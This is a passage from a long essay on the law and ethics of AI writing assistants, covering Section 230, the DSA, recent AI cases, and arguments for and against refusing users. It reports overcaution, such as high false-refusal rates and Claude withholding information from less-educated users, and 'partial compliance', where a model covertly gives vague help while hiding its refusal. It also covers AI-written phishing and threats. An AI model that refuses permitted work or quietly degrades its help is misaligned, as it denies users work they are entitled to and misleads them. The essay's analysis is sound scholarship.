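Because of the words "to the extent", one assistant can be exempt for some of its work and covered for the rest. Correcting spelling is clearly standard editing. A letter drafted from a one-line prompt needs marking because it contains far more than the input. Sending a finished email generates nothing to mark. A suggested phrase of three or four words is harder to classify, though requiring a mark on "I look forward to hearing from you" would be strange.

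A provider can say that a tone rewrite has not substantially altered the meaning if it keeps every demand and changes only the manner, but not if it drops the tenant's threat to withhold rent. The provider cannot know in advance which will happen, because models asked only to correct grammar have sometimes reversed a writer's point. It might instead rely on the first exception and call the button an assistive editing function. The two exceptions are alternatives in the text, so a literal reading would exempt a grammar checker even when it distorts an argument. That would be an odd result for a law meant to ensure people know when a machine has done the writing, and regulators could avoid it by holding that an edit which changes the meaning is not "standard".

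### Section 230 and the missing "not"

American law took a different approach. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, the internet provider that later won the Boy Scout's case, was legally the publisher of a libel posted on one of its bulletin boards, partly because it screened the boards for offensive posts. A few years earlier, a rival that removed nothing had escaped liability. Companies therefore had a reason not to moderate, and Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Act.

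Its main sentence provides that no "interactive computer service" shall be treated as the publisher or speaker of information provided by another "information content provider". Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information is a content provider. A company is therefore immune for what its users say but not for what it helps to develop, so the scope of its immunity depends on the meaning of "develop".

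The leading interpretation comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The website matched people renting out rooms with people looking for one. It made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and pick their preferences from menus. Two housing organisations argued that this broke housing discrimination laws. The site also had a blank box for additional comments, where some users expressed racial preferences.

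Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that a website helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Roommates.com had written the questions and required users to answer them, so it was not immune from liability for the questions or answers. It was immune for what users wrote in the comments box, because it had not asked for or encouraged anything discriminatory. An ordinary search engine that finds whatever the user types is also a "neutral tool", even when somebody uses it to look for a white flatmate.

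Kozinski also wrote that an operator who corrects spelling, removes obscenities or trims for length stays immune, provided the edits have nothing to do with the illegality. But if a user writes that a named person "did not steal the artwork" and the operator deletes the "not", the operator loses immunity because the edit turns an innocent message into a libel. The Ninth Circuit had already ruled in *Batzel v. Smith* (2003) that someone who made small changes to an email before publishing it had not developed its content.

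"Neutral" has a different meaning here than in Article 4. A European mere conduit may not modify the message at all, whereas an American website can edit heavily and delete freely, as long as it does not add the unlawful part. Roommates.com lost its immunity but still won the case in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit decided that the housing laws did not cover people's choice of flatmates.

Under this test, a program that only corrects spelling is clearly not liable, since the court used that example. If the tenant writes that her landlord "forgd" the certificate, a program that adds the missing letter is not responsible for the accusation. A grammar tool that makes larger changes is protected only if it preserves the meaning. Claude Haiku reversed the student's point about self-driving cars, which is the same kind of error as dropping the "not" in Kozinski's example. That error harmed nobody's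 reputation, but a similar one in a reference for a former employee could.

When a tool rewrites a message's tone, its maker's immunity depends on whether the unlawful content came from the user or the tool. Suppose the woman with the unfinished kitchen writes, "You took my deposit and vanished." If the tool changes this to "I have been unable to reach you since paying the deposit," the message is milder and contains nothing new that the builder could sue over. If it writes that he "fraudulently obtained" the deposit, it accuses him of a crime she had not mentioned. The same button can produce either version, so there is no general answer for all rewrites. A maker that wants to stay immune would do well to prevent its software from strengthening accusations, which a faithful assistant would avoid anyway.

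A full draft is hardest to defend. If the prompt is "Write to his employer and say he steals", the company can argue that the user supplied the libel and that its tool would have written any other letter in the same way. This argument is serious, because *Roommates.com* does protect tools that people misuse. But if the model invents three thefts from the till in March, nobody else provided that information, and the company is at least partly responsible for developing it. If the user supplies detailed allegations and asks for a letter that sets them out in order, the model adds much less, and the case for immunity is stronger. When a model produces an accusation in reply to an innocent request, the company can hardly point to another content provider.

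Section 230 gives some extra support to tools that only work on a user's text. The software it covers includes programs that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest" content, or that reorganise or translate it. By contrast, Justice Neil Gorsuch said during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI which generates poetry or polemics goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting, and is not protected, though this was only a remark and not a ruling. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the politicians who wrote Section 230, have also said that it does not cover what generative AI produces, but courts interpret the words of a statute and need not follow its sponsors' later opinions.

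### AI output in American courts

The best-known American rulings on AI text were decided on grounds other than conduit or neutral-tool rules. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely reported that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The judge held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the story as fact, because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon worked out that the story was false. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage.

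The same month, a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI proceed. Her son had killed himself after long conversations with one of the company's chatbots. The judge allowed her to treat the app as a defective product and declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle. Neither company based its defence on Section 230, so neither ruling addresses whether the statute covers a model's output.

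*Walters* would be a weak precedent for the maker of an email assistant. OpenAI won partly because the reader knew that a chatbot had produced the text and had been warned about errors. An employer who receives an email accusing an employee of stealing sees the sender's name and no such warning, so he has good reason to think that a person vouches for the accusation. The assistant's user has usually seen a disclaimer, but libel depends on how the recipient understands the message.

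### A provider that knows: Cox v. Sony

Section 230 does not affect intellectual property law, so a company whose customers infringe copyright needs another source of protection. The Supreme Court gave Cox Communications, an American internet provider, that protection on 25 March 2026. A monitoring company had notified Cox of more than 160,000 cases linking Cox customers' connections to suspected piracy, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox warned some customers and suspended others. Sony and other music companies said this was far too little and sued Cox for contributing to the infringement.

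All nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a company is not liable for "merely providing a service to the general public" while knowing that some people will use it to infringe, the ABA Journal reported. A company is liable only if it intended the infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the company induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

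Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the new rule. She would have kept the older test of "material contribution", according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). In copyright law, that phrase means knowingly giving substantial help to an infringer. Kozinski used the same words for a different question, which was whether a website helped to write the unlawful content.

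*Cox* is the most encouraging recent decision for someone who thinks of writing assistants as conduits, because it protects a provider that knew a good deal about what its customers were doing. Suppose a user pastes a newspaper's paywalled article into an email and sends it to 500 people. Gmail's delivery service would be in much the same position as Cox, and so would an assistant that fixed typing errors in the covering note, because a spelling checker is not tailored to piracy.

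The decision gives much less guidance on a model that writes out the article itself. *Cox* concerned a provider's liability for its customers' copying, and Cox had copied nothing. If an assistant reproduces a song's lyrics in a birthday message, a court would first have to decide whether the user or the company made the copy. If the company did, the claim would concern its own copying. *Cox* is also only about copyright, so it doesn't protect a company from a claim for defamation or for helping with a fraud.

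A European case raises the question of who does the copying. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, complains that Google's Gemini chatbot used its news articles to answer people's questions. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, recommended that the Court find that a chatbot can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances when it retrieves and reuses press articles in real time (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026)). Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, treats whether the chatbot's provider carries out those acts as a separate issue. The case is the first on generative AI to reach the Court, which does not have to follow his advice. The ruling could affect an assistant that searches the web while drafting, but not one that only polishes the user's own paragraph.

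### From freedom from liability to a duty to help

The typewriter argument failed to show that freedom from liability implies a duty to help. The liability rules do not show it either, because they were written to leave companies free to refuse. Congress passed Section 230 largely so that companies could remove offensive material without becoming liable for what they leave up. A second part of the statute protects a company that in good faith blocks material it considers obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. A law with that history does not support the claim that Google must help with a harassing letter.

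The DSA gives companies that block content less protection, but it does not forbid blocking. Under Article 7, an intermediary does not lose its liability exemption merely because it looks for and removes illegal content in good faith. It is less clear whether a conduit that blocks *lawful* messages keeps the exemption, since it might be "selecting" the information it transmits. Even then, it would lose the exemption but would not be ordered to carry the message. Intermediaries must also explain in their terms what they restrict, and apply those restrictions with regard for users' rights, including freedom of expression. If assistants counted as intermediaries, these duties would probably help a user facing a vague error message more than Article 4 would.

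American copyright law works in the same way. It offers internet providers a safe harbour if they adopt policies against repeat infringers. In Cox v Sony, the Supreme Court treated these provisions as defences only, which cannot create duties or liability, according to Mondaq's *What the Supreme Court ruling in Cox v Sony means*. The music companies therefore could not win merely by showing that Cox had failed to qualify for the safe harbour, and Cox could choose whether to disconnect suspected pirates.

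A legal exemption does not show that a company has done nothing wrong. Legislatures grant exemptions partly for practical reasons, such as the volume of messages and the danger that companies afraid of liability will block too much. Those reasons hold even when a particular company behaved badly. A provider that ignores thousands of credible warnings may be within its legal rights and still deserve criticism. Whether the maker of an assistant shares moral responsibility for a harmful letter depends on what it knew and contributed. Likewise, exposure to liability does not show that a company is acting wrongly. A company that could be liable for a defamatory draft has a financial reason to refuse, but it might reasonably accept the risk because most people who ask for accusatory letters have a genuine complaint.

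Liability does affect how often assistants refuse. In its comment on the Munich ruling, TCI Law observes that Google could largely protect itself by stopping its AI from making any negative statement about a person or company. Such a tool could not warn a user that an email looks like a scam. An email assistant that followed the same rule would refuse to draft the tenant's complaint, the kitchen owner's and almost every other letter that people want help with because it is difficult to write. Anyone who wants fewer refusals therefore has a good reason to want limited liability for drafts, perhaps like Bassini and Palumbo's proposal, in which the company would have to act only after a complaint.

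That would make refusals less attractive without prohibiting them. A company with full immunity could still refuse to draft a letter about withholding rent because it disliked the subject or feared bad publicity. A legislature that wanted to prevent this could make immunity conditional on helping with every lawful letter, much as Article 4 makes it conditional on leaving the message unaltered. Neither the DSA nor Section 230 contains such a condition.

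## The case from user autonomy against refusal

Even if no law requires a company to help the tenant with her letter, she may feel that she should decide what it says. Someone who thinks her assistant should help can appeal to user autonomy, her authority to decide what to think and say. At least four arguments against refusal start from that idea, and a person could accept any one of them and reject the rest. The arguments concern her speech, the privacy of her drafts, the needs of people who find writing difficult, and the number of innocent requests that assistants refuse.

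### The user as the speaker

The argument from expression runs as follows:

1. People have a right to say what they want, within the law.
2. When someone sends a message that an assistant helped to write, she is the one speaking.
3. A refusal makes it harder for her to say what she wants.
4. So refusing to help with a lawful message burdens her speech and needs a good justification.

Lawyers disagree about whose speech a model's output is. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that it is usually nobody's, because the company doesn't intend any particular sentence, the model doesn't intend anything, and the user's prompt only loosely determines the wording. They compare the output to black cloth. In 1969 the US Supreme Court protected students who wore black armbands to protest against the Vietnam War, but nobody thinks that making black cloth is speech.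 On this view, a user speaks when she sends a letter that a model wrote, and the First Amendment protects that speech, but it gives her no right to get the letter from the model.

Atkinson and colleagues attribute an opposing argument to Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, that people should have a right to receive AI output because they use it to improve their writing and research. Atkinson and colleagues reply that nobody is entitled to the best or easiest way of creating speech. They argue that a sculptor has no free-speech right to a machine gun, even though it might make a more impressive sculpture from marble than a hammer and chisel.

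This is a good answer to someone who demands a finished letter from a five-word prompt, but it works less well for lighter kinds of help. The woman with the unfinished kitchen had already written her complaint when she clicked "Professional", so the text reflects her intention much more closely than a typical chatbot reply reflects its user's. Atkinson and colleagues accept that protection is more likely the more closely someone directs the model. They would also require a government to justify any law that limits AI output and predictably affects what people go on to say.

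The autonomy argument is strongest against governments. If Congress ordered every assistant to refuse to help with letters about withholding rent, a tenant who wanted to write one would have a serious constitutional complaint. She would have no such complaint if Google adopted the same rule on its own, because the First Amendment restrains the government and not private companies. Google might even have a free-speech right to refuse.

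A defender of the argument can rightly reply that a private refusal may still burden speech, whatever the Constitution covers, and that the burden grows if most assistants refuse the same things. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) points out that advice on getting round unfair rules used to accumulate in public forums. If people take such questions to models that won't answer, the public stock of advice stops growing. For now, though, the tenant can type her own letter or try another assistant. Her speech gives Google a reason to help her, but other considerations can outweigh that reason more easily for Google than for a government.

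### Drafts that nobody sends

People often write to find out what they think, and they abandon many drafts. A tenant might type that her landlord is a crook, read it back and delete it. People who oppose refusal on privacy grounds argue that she should be able to do this without anyone judging her words, and that an assistant has to judge them before it can refuse.

The European Convention on Human Rights protects both interests, covering freedom of thought in Article 9 and respect for correspondence in Article 8. In *Procunier v. Martinez* (1974), the US Supreme Court struck down California rules that let prison staff censor letters that complained unduly or magnified grievances. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote separately, in a passage that Atkinson and colleagues quote, that the First Amendment also serves the human spirit, "a spirit that demands self-expression". An assistant that refused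 to help with bitter letters would be applying a similar rule. But the prison staff worked for the state, and the prisoners, unlike the assistant's users, could hardly send their letters another way.

Some evidence suggests that people write differently when they know that someone is keeping their words. In *I, Robot?*, Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2025) report that Weinberg, who has a speech impairment and types to communicate, began to avoid swear words and certain jokes when he recorded seven months of his conversations to train a personal model. He had chosen to make the recording, and he and his colleagues decided what went into the training data, so people might well be more inhibited when their words are stored on a stranger's server. However, this was one man's experience, and it concerned recording rather than refusal.

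That difference weakens the privacy argument considerably. An assistant can't correct a letter without processing it, and someone who asks for a rewrite has already submitted her text. If a filter on her phone scores the text, declines to rewrite it and keeps no copy, nobody else learns anything. A company whose assistant never refused but stored every draft for its staff to inspect would intrude on her far more. Being judged by a machine may be unpleasant even if no one sees the verdict, but processing text on the device, deleting it afterwards and reporting nothing would remedy most of the harm.

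Suggestions may also threaten freedom of thought more than refusals do. In the experiments with biased assistants, the suggestions changed people's stated opinions, and few participants noticed the bias. A user can see an open refusal and keep her original opinion.

### People who lose more when help stops

A refusal can delay one person by a minute and another by half an hour. Some people who cannot rely on speech use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which includes devices that speak or display what they type. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reports that speech can run at over 150 words a minute, while some people using text-based aids manage about 2. At that speed, a 60-word email takes 30 minutes, compared with 90 seconds for someone who types 40 words a minute.

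The argument from equal access is that everyone should have a fair chance to say what other people may say. Some people need software to do this, so a refusal excludes them from conversations that others can join unaided. Frisch and colleagues call predicting whole sentences the long-standing "holy grail" of such software, because it could save so much time and effort. Users already give up some control over wording to keep pace. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) cites research in which they did so to make a joke before the moment passed.

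Designers of communication aids tend to think users must be able to say anything. Frisch and colleagues recommend testing whether people can enter any text they want, including names and passwords that a model would struggle to predict. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) urges designers to let people express exactly what they mean, even when a model rates it as improbable. Both focus on unusual words more than offensive ones, but users who can't enter a swear word face the same problem as users who can't enter a surname.

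The argument also applies beyond specialised devices. *LaMPost* (2022) describes an experimental email editor for adults with dyslexia that offered outlines, subject lines, suggestions and rewrites. Several of these functions are now standard in ordinary email programs, so a person with dyslexia may depend on a feature that a colleague uses to save time. People writing in a second language may have a similar need. Assistants may also refuse some groups more often. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that the models it tested performed worse for people with less education or weaker English. Claude withheld information more often from less educated users, sometimes condescendingly. Those models are now old, and the study did not test email assistants, so it gives more reason to check today's products than to draw conclusions about them.

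An opponent can object that equal access means access to what other people have. A person with dyslexia has no better claim than anyone else to a fraudulent invoice, and an assistant that refuses to write one for anybody treats everybody alike. This objection holds for fraud but not for lawful messages, because other people can type a crude joke or a furious resignation letter even if their software would refuse to write it. Help with writing, like the help of a telephone relay operator, is meant to give its users the same freedom.

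A company could exempt only specialised disability aids from its refusal rules. That would leave out the many people with dyslexia who use Word or Gmail, unless the company made them prove their disability before the software would correct a rude email. Correcting everyone's lawful text would be simpler. A rule for drafting is harder to set, because the feature that saves one person half an hour of painful typing also composes whole letters for people who could easily have written them.

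### Most refusals may be mistakes

The argument from error depends mainly on arithmetic. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a content filter blocks 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. Out of a million requests:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
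| All requests | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the people the filter blocks were asking for anything harmful, even though it catches most harmful requests and wrongly blocks only a small share of innocent ones. This happens because innocent requests are far more common. If a company shouldn't obstruct innocent people without good reason, it needs a strong justification for using a filter like this.

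The best defence of this filter is that wrongly refusing a request does much less harm than wrongly allowing one. The filter blocks about 111 innocent requests for every harmful one. If each wrong refusal adds a minute of retyping, the total is under two hours, which seems minor compared with a fraud that would empty someone's savings. Opponents can reply that blocking a request doesn't always prevent the harm, since a fraudster can retype too. The minute is also an average, and if all 111 people used slow communication aids, they might lose more than 55 hours in total.

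The result also depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If 1 in 100 were harmful, the same filter would make 9,000 right refusals and 9,900 wrong ones, so nearly half of its refusals would be justified. If a better filter wrongly blocked only 1 innocent request in 100,000, the original million requests would produce about 10 wrong refusals alongside the 90 right ones. The argument therefore supports fewer and more accurate refusals, but it can't show that an assistant should never refuse.

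### How often current models refuse

Researchers usually measure refusals with requests they expect to trigger them, so the published rates are much higher than an ordinary email user would see. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology questions, a field where companies worry about bioweapons. Three models refused more than half of the prompts the researchers had written as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these legitimate prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, which suggests that it did not judge the risk well.

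*SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested workplace agents, the nearest comparison to an assistant that sends emails. It found that models wrongly held back 28.1% of the time when they should have acted, and wrongly went ahead 1.0% of the time when they should have stopped. However, the scenarios tested decisions about taking actions, and a model that wrongly holds back from acting may still draft a letter when asked.

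Pattison and colleagues studied requests closer to the tenant's situation. They had Google's Gemini generate 1,290 requests for help, most of them about getting round a rule that was unjust, badly applied or imposed without authority, including some rules set by landlords. Across 18 versions of recent models, the assistants failed to give usable help in 75.4% of the cases involving such rules. The figure was still 59.6% when the answer needed no knowledge that was dangerous in itself. In more than half of the refusals, the model discussed whether the rule should be obeyed before declining to help.

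Not all of these were false refusals, since a provider's policy may forbid helping people to break rules. The researchers also excluded requests to draft a complaint, which is what the tenant would most likely want. And a model that refuses less isn't necessarily better at telling unfair rules from fair ones. Grok 4 helped people evade 58.0% of the unfair rules, the highest rate in the study, but also 33.5% of the fair ones.

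The tweet-polishing experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues is probably the best guide to how often a rewrite button would refuse. Nearly all the models refused fewer than 2% of requests, roughly the error rate in the illustration, even though the topics were more sensitive than those in most office email.

Companies can reduce false refusals, though sometimes with some loss of safety. Pattison and colleagues cite a comparison of 32 models in which the safer ones had a strong tendency to refuse more harmless requests. But some false refusals come from avoidable features of the training. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained small models on example replies to dangerous questions. One of the models declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. When they cut the stock apology from the examples and kept only the explanation of the danger, Llama 3.1 8B answered 71% of the harmless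 questions in one test, up from 39%. The share of harmful questions it answered stayed at 2% in one test and rose from 2% to 6% in another. The leading models are much larger, so the gain might not carry over to them.

### How people react

People dislike refusals, even when the alternative is worse. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 Americans a series of 18 questions with prepared AI answers. Some answers were true, some were false, and some were refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. They preferred the false answers to the refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

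When two of the 18 answers were refusals, a short explanation raised satisfaction with them to 1.91. When four were refusals, the score rose only to 1.41, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The refusals in this study were for lack of information, and people may react differently when an assistant calls their letter inappropriate. Still, the result suggests that a company can't make up for a high refusal rate by explaining its refusals.

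In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied refusals based on content. They asked 480 people to imagine having a harmless or malicious motive and to judge five styles of reply. People preferred full help whichever motive they were given, so their annoyance at a refusal is weak evidence that it was wrong. They liked "partial compliance" next best, and it more than halved negative reactions compared with a flat refusal.

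This finding could mislead the designer of a writing assistant. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative but is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete" and never mentions refusing. That may be a tactful way to answer a question about a dangerous subject. But an assistant that quietly softened a tenant's letter to her landlord in this way would leave her thinking she had made her demand when she hadn't. An open refusal with a reason would serve her better, even though it would annoy her more.

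Some writers see value even in refusals of innocent requests. For *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked 22 creative writers to bring requests from their own work, then had a chatbot decline them in various tones and suggest alternatives. One writer who had been about to tweak the AI's output decided to look for more varied material first. Another, writing about a real religion, took a refusal as a warning that the AI might lead the story somewhere readers would dislike. But a writer who already knew what to do said a refusal would spoil the enjoyment, and some disliked what they saw as scolding.

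The writers in Qin and colleagues' study knew that refusals were coming, and they were reacting to samples rather than working to a deadline. They also disagreed about which stage of writing a refusal should interrupt, and Qin and colleagues conclude that users should be able to adjust such refusals. Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, found similar variety in interviews with 15 writers. Academics and others who cared most about content wanted to keep control of planning, while creative writers cared more about wording and revision. So autonomy doesn't always call for more help. A novelist exercises her autonomy when she switches on a setting that makes the assistant decline to write dialogue, but a company that imposes the setting on everyone overrides its users' autonomy.

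### A right to help or a right not to be hindered

All four arguments leave open whether the user can claim only that nobody should stop her from writing, or also that the company should help her. A neighbour who won't type her letter doesn't stop her from typing it herself, and most people would say he has respected her autonomy.

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy requires an adequate range of options as well as freedom from interference. On this view, people who struggle to write have a claim to some tool that works for them. But an adequate range need not include every option, and Raz thought autonomy gives people no reason to want bad ones. His view supports giving people a choice of good assistants more than it supports requiring each assistant to write whatever anyone asks.

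Whether a tool is hindering the user or merely not helping her also depends on the kind of assistance. A keyboard that blocked a word she had typed in full would plainly be hindering her. An email program that would not send her finished letter would come close, because sending is the one step she can't do by hand. A spelling checker that skips "abortiom" only leaves her to fix the word herself, but for someone who enters two words a minute through a switch, failing to offer a word can amount to blocking it.

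The argument from autonomy is less clear when a user types five words and asks for a letter. She wants the company's software to do most of the writing, and her authority over her own speech doesn't obviously extend to that. Rewriting is an intermediate case. A user who asks for a rewrite has already said what she wants to say, so a refusal denies her only the polish, though a poor writer may need that polish for anyone to take her seriously.

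Even if a company has no obligation to draft a letter for a user, it can hinder her by hiding that its writing assistant refused her request or changed it. She then doesn't know that she needs to write the letter herself or use another program.

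## The case from developer responsibility for refusal

The arguments from autonomy concern the person who writes a message, but the message also affects the person who receives it. Suppose a woman has reported her former husband to the police, and he writes to her: "Withdraw your statement or you'll regret it. I know which school your daughter goes to." He clicks "Professional", and the assistant returns a calmer version of the same threat. Many people would think that the assistant should not have helped him, even though the company that made it has not threatened anyone.

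The argument behind that reaction is roughly this:

1. Someone who knowingly contributes to another person's wrong shares the blame for it, unless they have a good enough reason to contribute.
2. A company whose assistant polishes threats contributes to them, and knows or should know that it does.
3. The company could make the assistant decline without harming other users too much.
4. So the assistant should decline.

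Whether a court would make the company pay is a separate matter, since the law protects some helpers who still deserve blame.

### When a helper shares the blame

Philosophers call this kind of involvement in someone else's wrong "complicity". According to Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), a person is complicit if she voluntarily contributes to a wrong and knows, or could and should have known, that she is contributing and that the act is wrong. She need not want the wrong to happen. People can contribute to a crime without joining the group that commits it, just as someone who gives a Boy Scout money at the door contributes to his troop's project without joining the troop.

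How much blame the helper deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible she is for contributing, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives the relationship as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint bears no blame because she is not acting voluntarily. A helper who knowingly lends the robbers a car still bears some blame from the first term, even if he has no interest in the robbery.

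Christopher Kutz instead holds people accountable for wrongs in which they intentionally participate, "independently of the actual difference I make", a principle Pauer-Studer (2018) quotes in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. One of his cases is the Allied bombing of Dresden, where so many planes took part that a single crew may have made no difference to the number of deaths. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains that the airmen still have a lasting moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa does not.

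These accounts leave a software company with different excuses. On Kutz's account, it can say that it never joined in the husband's project. Lepora and Goodin would reject that excuse because they think a knowing contribution is enough, but they would give some weight to the excuse that the husband could easily have managed without the company's help. Kutz would not accept that second excuse from anyone who took part.

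Kutz defines participation very broadly, though. He would hold an engineer accountable for designing control modules that they have reason to believe end up in land mines, even if they are sceptical about their employer's aims. The example fits a programmer's relationship with her employer better than a company's relationship with one of its millions of users. Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, since people who are good at rationalising may feel no tension. She asks instead whether people can coherently describe their own role as harmless, given what they take part in. By that standard, a company that advertises more persuasive letters can't coherently claim that it has no influence on the letters' effects.

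### A polished threat, factor by factor

The husband's threat is equally bad whether the assistant corrects two commas or composes the whole letter. The company shares almost none of his purpose at any level of assistance, because it wants subscribers and has no wish to frighten the woman. The level matters much more to responsibility and contribution.

Responsibility depends partly on knowledge. No employee reads the letter, but Lepora and Goodin also count what a helper could and should have found out. A company is not at fault for missing a threat that no available filter could detect, but a filter could probably flag the words "or you'll regret it" in this letter. The maker of a spelling checker might reasonably never analyse the letter as a whole, because the checker can work one word at a time. A drafting tool needs the user to explain roughly what the letter should achieve, so its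 maker is in a better position to find out that the letter is a threat.

Lepora and Goodin judge how central a contribution is by considering the different ways the wrong might have happened, weighting them by probability, and asking in what share of them the help was necessary. The husband had already written his threat. If he would have sent it unpolished nine times out of ten, the polishing was necessary in only a tenth of cases. Help with drafting would be much more central for someone who couldn't write a convincing letter at all.

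Rival assistants lower that share, though not to zero. Lepora and Goodin regard each shot from a four-person firing squad as potentially essential, because the other three guns might jam. Google's help would likewise become essential if Microsoft and Apple both refused.

They also consider how close the help is to the harm and whether the helper made the plan or only followed it. An assistant that sends the email takes the last step, which is hard to reverse, whereas a draft it corrects does nothing until the husband decides to send it. If he types only "get her to withdraw her statement", the assistant has to work out how to pressure her, so its maker has contributed to the plan as well as the wording.

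Suppose, using invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, that a threatening letter's badness is 0.8, the company's responsibility is 0.5 and its shared purpose is 0. If correcting the letter contributes 0.1 and drafting it contributes 0.6, the company's blame is 0.04 for correcting and 0.24 for drafting, six times as much. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the comparison explains why someone might want an assistant to refuse to draft a threat and not care whether it corrects the punctuation in one.

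Complicity doesn't settle whether the company should refuse, because even a blameworthy contribution can be the lesser evil. Lepora and Goodin discuss humanitarian aid, where giving supplies to a warlord may be the only way to stop other people from starving. They think aid workers should admit that they are contributing to a wrong and then explain why it is justified. The maker of a rewrite button that helps a million honest people and a few hundred bullies could make the same argument.

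### Scale, foresight and effort

A company that sets a rule for its writing assistant is deciding about every threatening letter users ask for, whereas a secretary who types one such letter makes a single bad decision. If just one in a million of Gmail's 3 billion users got help with a threat each year, that would be 3,000 threats, too many for the company to describe as an isolated lapse.

But the same rule applies to every innocent user, so scale multiplies wrong refusals as well as threats. In the earlier illustration, the filter blocked about 111 innocent requests for each harmful one. Scale therefore makes it more important to choose the right rule, but it does not show that the assistant should refuse.

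The harm was also foreseeable. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) listed malicious uses among the dangers nearly a year before ChatGPT appeared, so no company can now claim surprise that people use models to threaten or defraud others. A defender of neutral tools can reply that knife manufacturers also foresee stabbings. Foreseeing a type of misuse is different from knowing about a particular case, and it gives a company a reason to take precautions, but refusal is only one possible precaution. The reply is weaker when the company could easily check the particular case, as it could with the husband's letter.

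The argument from effort is that a model makes wrongdoing quicker and more effective. Most of the evidence concerns phishing, emails that trick people into handing over money or passwords. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, reports that personalised messages take 96% less time to produce with AI and are harder to tell from routine mail. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), another review, describes an earlier study in which AI-written scam emails posing as internal messages worked as well as ones written by communications professionals.

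*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports the largest differences. AI judges rated 99.7% of the emails from a GPT model as persuasive, compared with 32.7% of a sample of real phishing emails, but these judges may favour machine-written prose. The study attributes the difference mainly to personal context rather than fluent writing, so it is weaker evidence against a button that only improves the prose.

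Total losses are hard to estimate. The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in its report on 2025, which recorded 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to online crime. The true share may be higher, since victims often can't tell that a scammer used AI. But the AI figure also covers cloned voices, fake videos and forged documents, so it is a poor measure of email fraud. None of these sources shows how much fraud involves an assistant inside Gmail or Word, and a fraudster refused by one assistant can usually find another model. Refusal might still deter people who act on impulse, such as an angry former husband, more than it deters professional criminals.

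### The secretary who might object

Businessmen who wanted to send a dishonest letter used to dictate it to someone who might object. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people behave differently when they delegate to a machine, and whether machines are more likely to cheat than people.

In the basic task, participants watched ten private die rolls and reported the results. They earned one cent for a reported one, two cents for a two and so on, so anyone could make more money by lying. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the job to a machine in one of three ways:

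| How people gave the report | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting it themselves | About 95% |
| Telling the machine exactly what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Choosing example data, honest or dishonest, to train the machine | About 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that delegating lets people profit from a lie without having to put it into words. With a rewrite button, the user usually has to supply the lie, but someone who asks for "a letter that gets me a refund" leaves the assistant to decide how much to exaggerate. Drafting may therefore encourage dishonesty in a way that correcting doesn't.

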